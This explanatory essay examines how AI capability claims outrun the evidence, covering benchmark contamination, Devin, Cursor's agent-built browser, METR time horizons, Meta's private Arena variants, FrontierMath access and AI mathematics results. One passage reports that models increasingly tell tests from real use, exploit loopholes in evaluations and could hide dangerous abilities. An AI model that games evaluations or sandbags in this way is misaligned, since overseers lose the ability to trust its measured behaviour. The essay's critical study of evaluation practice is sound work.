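OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark, for up to 15 turns per problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and the original fix when given little more than its identification number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word, and GPT-5.2 wrote out an exact fix. These examples show that all three models had been trained on some of the material. But OpenAI printed only one striking case per model and did not report how many problems showed strong signs of contamination for each, so readers cannot tell how much of any score came from memorization.

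OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It also asked for more tests written privately by experts. The research group Epoch AI still publishes results for the older test, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the test "Flawed".

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A project's maintainers may not want code that passes even a fair test, because they also have to read it, document it and change it later. Several of the failures in Answer.AI's tests of Devin were of this kind. Devin produced an example of a colour theme that looked right until someone tried to modify it and found that the theme did nothing. In another task, it added a software package even though the project already used a similar one.

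In August 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities, published results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from real open-source projects. The model passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but METR judged that none of the passing changes it reviewed could be merged as they stood. They often lacked adequate tests or documentation, or were poorly written. The study was small and the model is now old, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still warns that agents' performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole.

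Companies can also count how many of an agent's proposed changes their customers merge. Cognition's *Devin annual performance review 2025* reports that Devin's merge rate doubled in a year. The merge rate is closer to what a buyer wants to know than a test score is, but customers may have learned to give Devin only the tasks it handles well.

### Cursor's web browser

On 14 January 2026 Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, announced a much larger project. Cursor's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* described hundreds of agents "building a web browser from scratch". The agents had run for nearly a week and written over a million lines of code. The post included a short video of web pages on a screen and a link to the code, but no instructions for running it. Michael Truell, the chief executive, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm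 of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

Two days later a programmer tried to compile the code, or turn it into a program a computer can run, and the attempt failed with 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) also reports that none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly. It accepts that Cursor never explicitly said the browser worked, but argues that Cursor's post gave that impression.

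Wilson Lin, the engineer who ran the project, replied on the forum Hacker News as wilsonzlin. He said that the system sometimes left the code incomplete but did "converge", and that he had now added a newer version that fixed the problem. The last 100 of the project's nearly 30,000 saved versions were not enough to show that the browser had never compiled, but they did show that Cursor had invited people to inspect code they could not run.

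By 19 January the code worked for outsiders. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the well-known programmer Willison (2026) described compiling it and getting a browser window that displayed Google's home page and his own blog legibly, though the tab name was garbled and a huge plus sign appeared near the search button. He was very impressed, and The Decoder used his reaction in *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems*, an article with "a working browser" in its headline.

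The words "from scratch" were harder to defend, because the code used parts of Servo, an existing browser engine, to break up web pages and match style rules, and a library called Taffy for two kinds of page layout. Some readers concluded that the agents had only combined other people's software. In a second reply, wilsonzlin disputed this, saying the agents were developing the text, drawing and document systems themselves, but he agreed that the agents should have written some of the borrowed parts. He had begun removing those parts.

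A browser developer in the same discussion agreed that the code was more than borrowed parts, but thought that made it worse. Its method of drawing pages did not follow the web's published standards, and the developer called it "a uniquely bad design" that could never support a real browser engine. Willison and this developer were judging different things. A page's legibility is visible on the screen, but judging whether anyone could build on the code requires reading it.

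Lin gave a fuller account in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). He said that about 2,000 agents had run at once at the peak, and that he had let them save code with small errors because requiring every version to compile would have slowed them all down. The agents had switched JavaScript off, so the browser could not run the programs that most modern websites depend on. Cursor had never meant the browser to be a usable product. If the announcement had included these facts, it would have been an accurate report of an interesting experiment.

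*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that the critic, embedding-shapes, then built a browser too, by guiding a single agent for three days. The resulting 20,000 lines of code displayed web pages without any outside Rust libraries. Cursor's version had about 1.6 million lines by then. Agents could produce a basic browser in January 2026, so Cursor's goal was not absurd. But the numbers of lines and agents, which made the announcement sound impressive, were a poor measure of what the agents had achieved.

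### METR's time horizons

A percentage on a fixed benchmark stops being informative once most systems score near the top. METR instead expresses ability as a length of time. It has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then has an agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the probability that the agent completes a task is

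1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best figure in March 2025 was about one hour. Horizons were now doubling about every 3.6 months.

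The 27 hours refer to human working time. An agent usually finishes much faster, and the figure does not mean that it can run unattended for 27 hours. The agent is also not dependable on tasks of that length, since it fails half of them. If b were 1, for example, it would reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person up to about seven hours. Failures are also concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks of about one and a half to three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore correct only some of the failures.

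The people whom METR times are also new to the project. An employee who knows the code well might do a "two-hour" task much faster, so the horizon reflects how long a capable newcomer would take.

Long tasks are expensive to time, so METR had few at first. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set. The November update added longer tasks.

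Outside analysts have found the trend more robust than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could become 12 or 62. The trend could also change if METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which the analysis could not test.

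Lengthening tasks by the same multiple does not always make them harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes differed little in difficulty. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

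The most important limit is that models did much worse when METR gave them work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Laboratories train models heavily on problems that a computer can mark, which are also the kind METR can most easily measure.

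Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based estimates of AI time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. This is evidence that a horizon should not be read as the amount of ordinary work an agent can take over. It does not show that METR mismeasured its own tasks, because Naam inferred the estimates from models' scores on another index. METR itself warns against equating horizons with ordinary work, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the chart as a screenshot, without the warnings.

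### Overclaims that later came true

The job in Cognition's video took Brown 36 minutes. By late 2026 the best public agents completed half of a set of tasks that take people 27 hours, so one of them would very probably have completed that job. Much of what Cognition announced in 2024 is now true of coding agents in general, including that they can find and fix bugs on their own.

Cognition's statements were still overclaims in March 2024. The company wrote in the present tense about a system that solved about one in seven problems on the benchmark it chose, and a customer who signed up then would have received that system. Cognition would have made an unusually good forecast if it had written that agents would be able to do such jobs within two or three years.

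Criticism also goes out of date. Answer.AI's three successes in 20 were good evidence about Devin at the end of 2024, but anyone who cites them as evidence about the agents of 2026 is overclaiming too. Other parts of the original announcement remain doubtful, including its description of Devin as a "skilled teammate". A skilled teammate has to notice when a task is impossible or not worth doing, and tests with checkable answers measure little of that.

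The video did not show how soon its claims would come true. Dostert expected useful machine translation within about five years of the 1954 demonstration, but it took decades. Successive systems' scores on a shared test, even a flawed one, gave a better indication of the pace because they showed how much the systems had improved. In August 2024, five months after Devin's launch, OpenAI was cleaning up SWE-bench to track that progress.

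## Llama 4 and FrontierMath: developers with privileged access to the test

Scores on a shared test are easier to compare than launch videos if every developer takes the test on the same terms. In two prominent cases, the terms differed. Meta tried at least 27 private models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. It advertised the rating of a version it did not release. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had most of the solutions when it announced a record score in December 2024.

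### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, anyone can type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Users write new requests every day, so developers cannot simply memorise the questions. By May 2025 the site had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, according to LMArena (2025).

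A simple win rate would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The site therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, choosing the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. RoboArena did the same for robot policies, but on a different scale. On the site's scale, leaving ties aside, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one that a user prefers the higher-rated model. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance, and a 10-point lead only about 51%.

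### The ranked model and the released one

Meta's launch text, which Willison reproduced, credited Llama 4 Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", a score that ranked second. The Maverick model released for download was different from the one tested, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that attentive testers noticed the difference. The word "experimental" partly disclosed this, but it did not tell readers that they could not get the version with that rating.

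Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The released version ranked 32nd on Arena, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). With Arena's "style control" setting, which adjusts for length and formatting, the experimental model fell only from second to fifth. Either the adjustment was incomplete or Meta had also tuned the model in ways the setting does not measure.

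The 32nd place probably makes Maverick look worse than it was. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks. The Decoder also noted that many models on Arena had nearly the same score, and that some old ones ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Some critics suspected that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied it and blamed uneven results on early technical problems at the services running the models. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but his account fits what Arena found. His account does not support the more serious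 accusation that Meta trained Llama 4 on test questions.

### Twenty-seven private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies could enter unreleased models on Arena under false names before such launches, see their ratings and publish only the one they liked. The researchers collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and worked out who had made the anonymous models, partly from the models' answers about their identity. They counted 27 from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images, for a total of 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

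This is best-of-n selection applied to whole models. Even if all 27 variants were equally good, each one's measured rating would differ from its true rating by a random error, because different people vote on different answers. If these errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about 2.0 × s above the true rating.

The value of s depends on the number of votes, v. For a model that meets opponents of equal strength with well-established ratings, it is roughly

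s = 350 / √v.

After 1,000 votes, s is about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 22 points by luck. After 3,000 votes, the gain would be about 13 points.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself. They entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model had performed about equally in Cohere's own tests, but on Arena they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

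LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company can exploit noise when it can discard the lower score.

LMArena had a better objection to the paper's simulation, which suggested much larger gains. Singh and colleagues report these gains inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena replied that the result depended on how much the simulated variants differed in quality, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. The formula above gives about 14 points for that case, so LMArena's figure is a reasonable estimate of the gain from luck.

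A company can also gain by finding a variant that really is better at winning votes. LMArena saw nothing wrong with this, saying that "A good benchmark should help people find the best model." That argument works if the company releases the variant it picked and if Arena's voters want the same things as the company's customers. Meta released a different version from the experimental model it had picked. Luck could have lifted the experimental model a few places, but the released version's fall to 32nd was too large for luck and must have been mostly due to the experimental model's special tuning.

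Private entries also give a company data, because a developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every request sent to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. To measure the effect of such data, they trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests that resemble Arena's, when the mixture contained no Arena data, and 49.9% when it contained 70%. The data helped little on other tasks, as one would expect if the model had learned patterns specific to the test. But another language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show how many human votes a company would gain.

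The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on Arena. Arena, in turn, depends on the companies whose models it ranks. The two sides still disagree about fairness. LMArena says its testing policy had been public since March 2024, any developer could use it, and Cohere had nine models tested before release in early 2025. Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested privately before their study, and only some companies seem to have known they could enter many variants.

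### How Arena changed its rules

In May 2025 Arena began marking a rating as "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label stayed until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. Meta's 27 models would have exceeded the limit. A company that tested only ten would not get the label, even though the top score among ten equally good variants is still about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average.

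Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) goes further, treating any rating that includes votes from before the release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. A company that publishes a rating before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Companies also cannot stop a test of a public model once it has begun. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

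Under these rules, Meta could not have kept its second place. But companies may still test several variants and withdraw the weak ones without publishing their ratings, so readers cannot see how many variants a company tried. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every rating permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private models at a time.

### Who had the FrontierMath answers

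Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written the problems, many of which would take a specialist hours to solve, and the best models solved about 2%. Epoch did not publish the problems. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email, so many people assumed that no AI company could see them.

On 20 December OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives the exact figure as 25.2%. Also on 20 December, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The line did not mention that OpenAI had access to the problems.

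That came out in January 2025, after a contractor complained in the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until about the time of o3's launch, and that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI whether it had used its access anyway, but had received no answer by publication.

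Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms of its contract with OpenAI, which had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else. Epoch also conceded that the contract had not barred it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

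OpenAI could have benefited from its access without training on the solutions, since it could run the test repeatedly while adjusting its models (adaptive overfitting). Several commenters on the LessWrong post raised this, and one added that rivals could not do the same. An OpenAI researcher said the company had neither trained on the problems nor used them to guide o3's development. No public evidence contradicts that, but outsiders could not check it.

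Besiroglu had also written that Epoch could verify scores independently with a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen. Around the same time, Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said Epoch was still developing that set. He believed OpenAI's score was legitimate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

### Why the released o3 scored about 10%

Epoch published its test of the released o3 on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). The model solved about 10% of the problems. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's.

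Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and check its work. OpenAI may also have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. If the larger set kept nearly all of the earlier problems, a model that had solved 45 of the 180 would score about 15% on the larger set even if it failed every new problem. The change of problems therefore probably explains only part of the difference in scores.

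The ARC Prize Foundation tested o3 before its release. BusinessGhana quotes it as saying that the public version was "a different model" and that every version on sale was smaller than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for speed and practical use.

The foundation's results support this explanation. In its ARC-AGI test, the solver must work out the rule behind each puzzle from a few coloured grids. In December 2024 the early o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles, or 87.5% with about 170 times as much computing power. The released o3 solved 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI neither owned the test puzzles nor had their answers, so this large drop suggests that the drop on FrontierMath could also have happened without cheating.

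OpenAI's 25% score may well have been accurate for one model using a great deal of computing power, but it was about two and a half times what the product that customers received four months later scored.

### The holdout set and the errors of 2026

OpenAI receives the statements of the 50 holdout problems but not their solutions. If a model does much worse on these than on the other problems, its developer has probably benefited from knowing the answers. Epoch took no part in OpenAI's December run, so nobody has made that comparison for the 25% score. If a model solves a quarter of the 50 problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 39%, so the comparison could reveal wholesale memorisation but would probably miss a small advantage.

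Keeping problems secret also means few people can check them. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The errors had survived for a year and a half. If a third of the problems had no correct answer on file, even a perfect mathematician could not have scored much above 67%. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI says it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the revised test.

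### ImageNet rebuilt

Cases like these attract attention because something went wrong. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 critiques from 2014 to 2024 and described problems including contamination and gaming of results. But they deliberately collected papers about the faults of benchmarks, so their review cannot show how often benchmarks mislead. Researchers get better evidence by building a new test the same way as an old one and running the same models on both.

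In 2019 Benjamin Recht and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a new set of 10,000 images for the image-recognition test ImageNet. They collected photographs from the same website as the original team and asked online workers to check the labels in the same way. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, and by 3 to 15 points on a new set for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark.

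The ranking of the models hardly changed, however, and those with the best scores on the old test tended to lose the least. Adaptive overfitting should have made them lose the most, since the newest and best models came after years of adjustment to the old images. Recht's group concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. In 2020 another team found that much of the drop came from a statistical bias in how Recht's group had matched the new images to the old ones. Correcting for this bias left about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained.

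ImageNet's size helps explain why it held up so well. Researchers usually reported accuracy on 50,000 images. For a model that is right 75% of the time, chance gives a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, so the top score among 1,000 equally good models would exceed their true accuracy by only about 0.6 points. On 180 FrontierMath problems, a model that solves a quarter has a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the top score among ten such models would be about 5 points too high. These figures cover only the luck in choosing among finished models. A team that uses each score to decide what to change next can gain more.

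### Baidu's extra submissions

ImageNet's organisers also ran a test on 100,000 images whose answers they kept hidden. Teams could submit their systems' output to a server for scoring at most twice a week. In May 2015 the Chinese company Baidu announced an error rate of 4.58%, below Google's 4.82%. The organisers found that Baidu's team had used at least 30 accounts to make about 200 submissions in six months, including 40 in five days. They barred the team from the contest for a year. Baidu apologised and dismissed the team's leader.

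The standard deviation on a test of that size is about 0.07 points, so the best of 200 equally good systems would gain at most about 0.2 points by luck, and Baidu's lead was 0.24. Its submissions were probably similar, which reduces the gain, so the system was very likely close to its announced accuracy. But the margin was small enough that the extra attempts could have decided who came first. The organisers exposed the breach within weeks because their server had recorded every attempt. Arena had comparable records of Meta's 27 variants, but its rules allowed the variants.

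### GSM1k and contamination

Contamination can also inflate language models' scores. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI checked GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, for this effect. They paid people to write about 1,200 new problems without help from AI, matched them to the old ones in difficulty, and kept the new set, called GSM1k, private.

In the published version of the study, some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text word for word tended to lose more, which suggests memorisation, although the relationship was only moderate. Even the models that had overfitted could solve many problems they had never seen. A buyer who relied on the old scores would have overrated some of the smaller models but been roughly right about the best ones.

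Those models are long out of date, and a small gap in 2024 is weak evidence about the tests that companies quote now, as the contamination of SWE-bench showed.

### Private test sets

The ARC Prize Foundation protects its test at two levels. It tests commercial models on an unpublished "semi-private" set, but has to send the questions to the companies' computers. Its contest uses a separate private set, and entrants submit programs that run without an internet connection. Only the contest arrangement prevents companies from saving the questions. FrontierMath has the same weakness as the semi-private set whenever Epoch tests a model over the internet, and the LessWrong commenters disagreed about how likely companies were to search their records for the problems.

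Keeping test questions secret does not stop developers from training on similar ones. In December 2025 the foundation described a case in which Google's Gemini 3 named the correct colours while working on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention the test. The model's training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material. The model may also have learned to solve such puzzles in general. A high score on hidden puzzles is evidence of that, but it is weaker evidence of the broad ability to learn new things that the puzzles' designer set out to measure. The best scores Epoch AI lists are now 99% on the first version of the test and 96% on the second.

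A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They worry mainly that a model could hide a dangerous ability, which is the reverse of an overclaim. But a developer who quotes such a test could also overstate how safely the model behaves, even if nobody had seen the questions in advance.

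## AI mathematics: from the Erdős claims of 2025 to checked proofs

In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved mathematics problems, but all ten already had published solutions. An unsolved problem seems an ideal hidden test because no model can have seen the answer, but GPT-5 could have seen these. A year later OpenAI was releasing hundreds of new results, many with computer-checked proofs. It was still hard to tell how often its models failed, what the failures cost and how much people had helped.

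### The ten Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems in his papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) recounts how Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University saw problem 339 there and thought it looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven others.

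Sellke wrote that the ten problems were "listed as open", which was true, but on Bloom's site "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and that all of them had been open for decades. "Found solutions" can mean locating existing ones, but "previously unsolved" was false. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". It soon disappeared, and The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted their mistake.

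ChatGPT had given Sawhney a reference, but Weil's post left out the earlier authors. At least one critic went too far in blaming the model. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had copied answers from the internet and presented them "as its own".

The literature search itself was useful. By February 2026, AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved in four months, compared with 111 such changes recorded on Bloom's site in the twenty months to August 2025. The tools did this mostly by finding old papers. Google's Gemini, for example, found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that settled problem 1089.

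Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, made the same mistake as Weil. On Christmas morning 2025 he posted a solution to problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Ten days later Barreto and his friend Liam Price obtained a proof of problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first recognised autonomous solution of an Erdős problem by AI, but limits the claim to what a search can establish, "with no prior literature found as of the date of this writing".

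### First Proof

In *First Proof* (2026), eleven mathematicians, including Abouzaid and Blumberg, tried to prevent models from reusing existing solutions by posing ten questions from their own research that they had answered but never published. Each question had a proof of roughly five pages or less. They published the questions on 5 February 2026 and put the answers online in encrypted form, to be unlocked about a week later. Models could search the web freely without finding the answers, and the organisers could not easily change an answer after seeing the models' output.

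The ten questions were not a random sample of research mathematics. The organisers had tried about twenty on Google's and OpenAI's models, partly to find the limits of what the models could solve. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that in the organisers' own tests, the models produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct. Someone had already published a proof almost identical to one of those two. An archived copy of a contributor's website also held a sketch of the answer to another question, but the models failed to complete it.

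OpenAI published its attempts at all ten problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six had a high chance of being correct, but OpenAI withdrew one of them after experts examined it. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Google DeepMind's Aletheia system appeared to solve six, though experts disagreed about one. Together, AI systems may have at least partly solved as many as eight of the ten.

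First Proof's rules excluded mathematical help from people, but the organisers did not enforce them. In a statement quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, OpenAI disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked promising in earlier attempts. A mathematician who does this is choosing among the model's attempts, much as a presenter picks the best of several outputs. The Stack reports that OpenAI kept no clear transcripts, so outsiders could not judge how much the suggestions had helped.

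For the second round, in June, the organisers ran every test themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They accepted only systems built on public models and gave each one 24 hours with no human contact. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university systems that called public models repeatedly and checked their work. About thirty specialists refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them.

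At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system solved six or seven. Six successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from 26% to 88%. The organisers had confirmed beforehand that several other models could not solve any of the ten in 30 minutes, so the round probably understates how well AI would have done on routine lemmas.

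The organisers published the solutions, the referees' reports, the logs and the costs, which ranged from $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to $4,799 for the system from the University of California, Los Angeles. The referees often found routine steps worked out meticulously while the hardest step rested on "standard arguments" that nobody had supplied. A non-specialist could easily have mistaken such a proof for a complete one.

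### What a proof checker guarantees

Thirty referees could grade 39 solutions, but they could not have kept up with hundreds of long papers. A proof checker can do part of this work. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, someone first writes the theorem as a formal statement. The proof must derive that statement from axioms and earlier theorems, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Authors can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", so a proof without "sorry" has no such gaps, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) explains. Anyone can rerun the check, including with a second, independent kernel.

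If the check succeeds, the formal statement follows from the axioms, regardless of who chose the theorem or how many other proofs failed. A curated robot demonstration gives little information about objects its makers did not try, whereas a theorem about all whole numbers covers every whole number. However, a system that proves such a general theorem may still fail on the next problem.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Bailey (2022), in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, pointed out that one exercise published by OpenAI had an f where the problem needed a g. A flawless proof of the altered statement could still fail to answer the original question. A slip can also make the assumptions contradict each other, so that any conclusion follows. Lean would likewise accept a short proof of the weakened Goldbach conjecture in the printed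 trace of Lenat's AM program, but that proof would settle nothing about the real conjecture.

Checking the statements is usually much less work than checking the proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, for ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, a reader had to compare twelve formal statements with the originals instead of checking 249 pages of argument. But Lean cannot establish that a result is new. It would have accepted a correct proof of problem 333 in December 2025, 48 years after Erdős published his own.

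### The results of 2026

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Erdős thought that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane could grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. Nine mathematicians discussed the proof in a companion paper. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

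OpenAI's ten August results were on problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had all been open for at least a decade, and each result came with a Lean proof. In September the company announced that a newer model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem (one of the seven Millennium Prize problems) and more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems.

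One of the October papers concerns the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that these zeros all have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded them only from narrowing slivers at the edges of the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry also rules out real parts below 1/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so it is unlikely to mean something other than the intended claim.

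Laboratories chose which of these problems to attempt and announce, so their lists cannot show how much of mathematics AI has affected. According to Leech and colleagues, the October papers appear to solve 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but that ranking is based on AI models' judgement.

In October, 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. A release made up mostly of counterexamples would be less impressive, because they can be easier to find than general proofs.

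### From "it did this" to "it can generally do this"

Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, calls results such as the unit distance proof an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). A developer who claims that a system can generally do so must supply more information. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) lists what such a claim depends on, including the expense, the level of human supervision, the field, the success rate and the quality of the work.

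Some laboratories have published the denominator, the number of problems they tried, and others have not.

| Release in 2026 | Problems tried | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 | 4 solved, and old solutions found for 9 |
| OpenAI, First Proof, February | 10 | About 5 solved |
| Google DeepMind, First Proof, February | 10 | About 6 solved |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 | 9 solved |
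| OpenAI, August | Not given | 10 solved |
| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 | Results on 372 |

For First Proof, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published their failed attempts, so outsiders could examine the mistakes. The larger releases mostly report totals. When the August results appeared, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount of money on without solving them. With no published count, a writer at Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures it tried, and recalled an OpenAI researcher mentioning failures on Millennium Prize problems.

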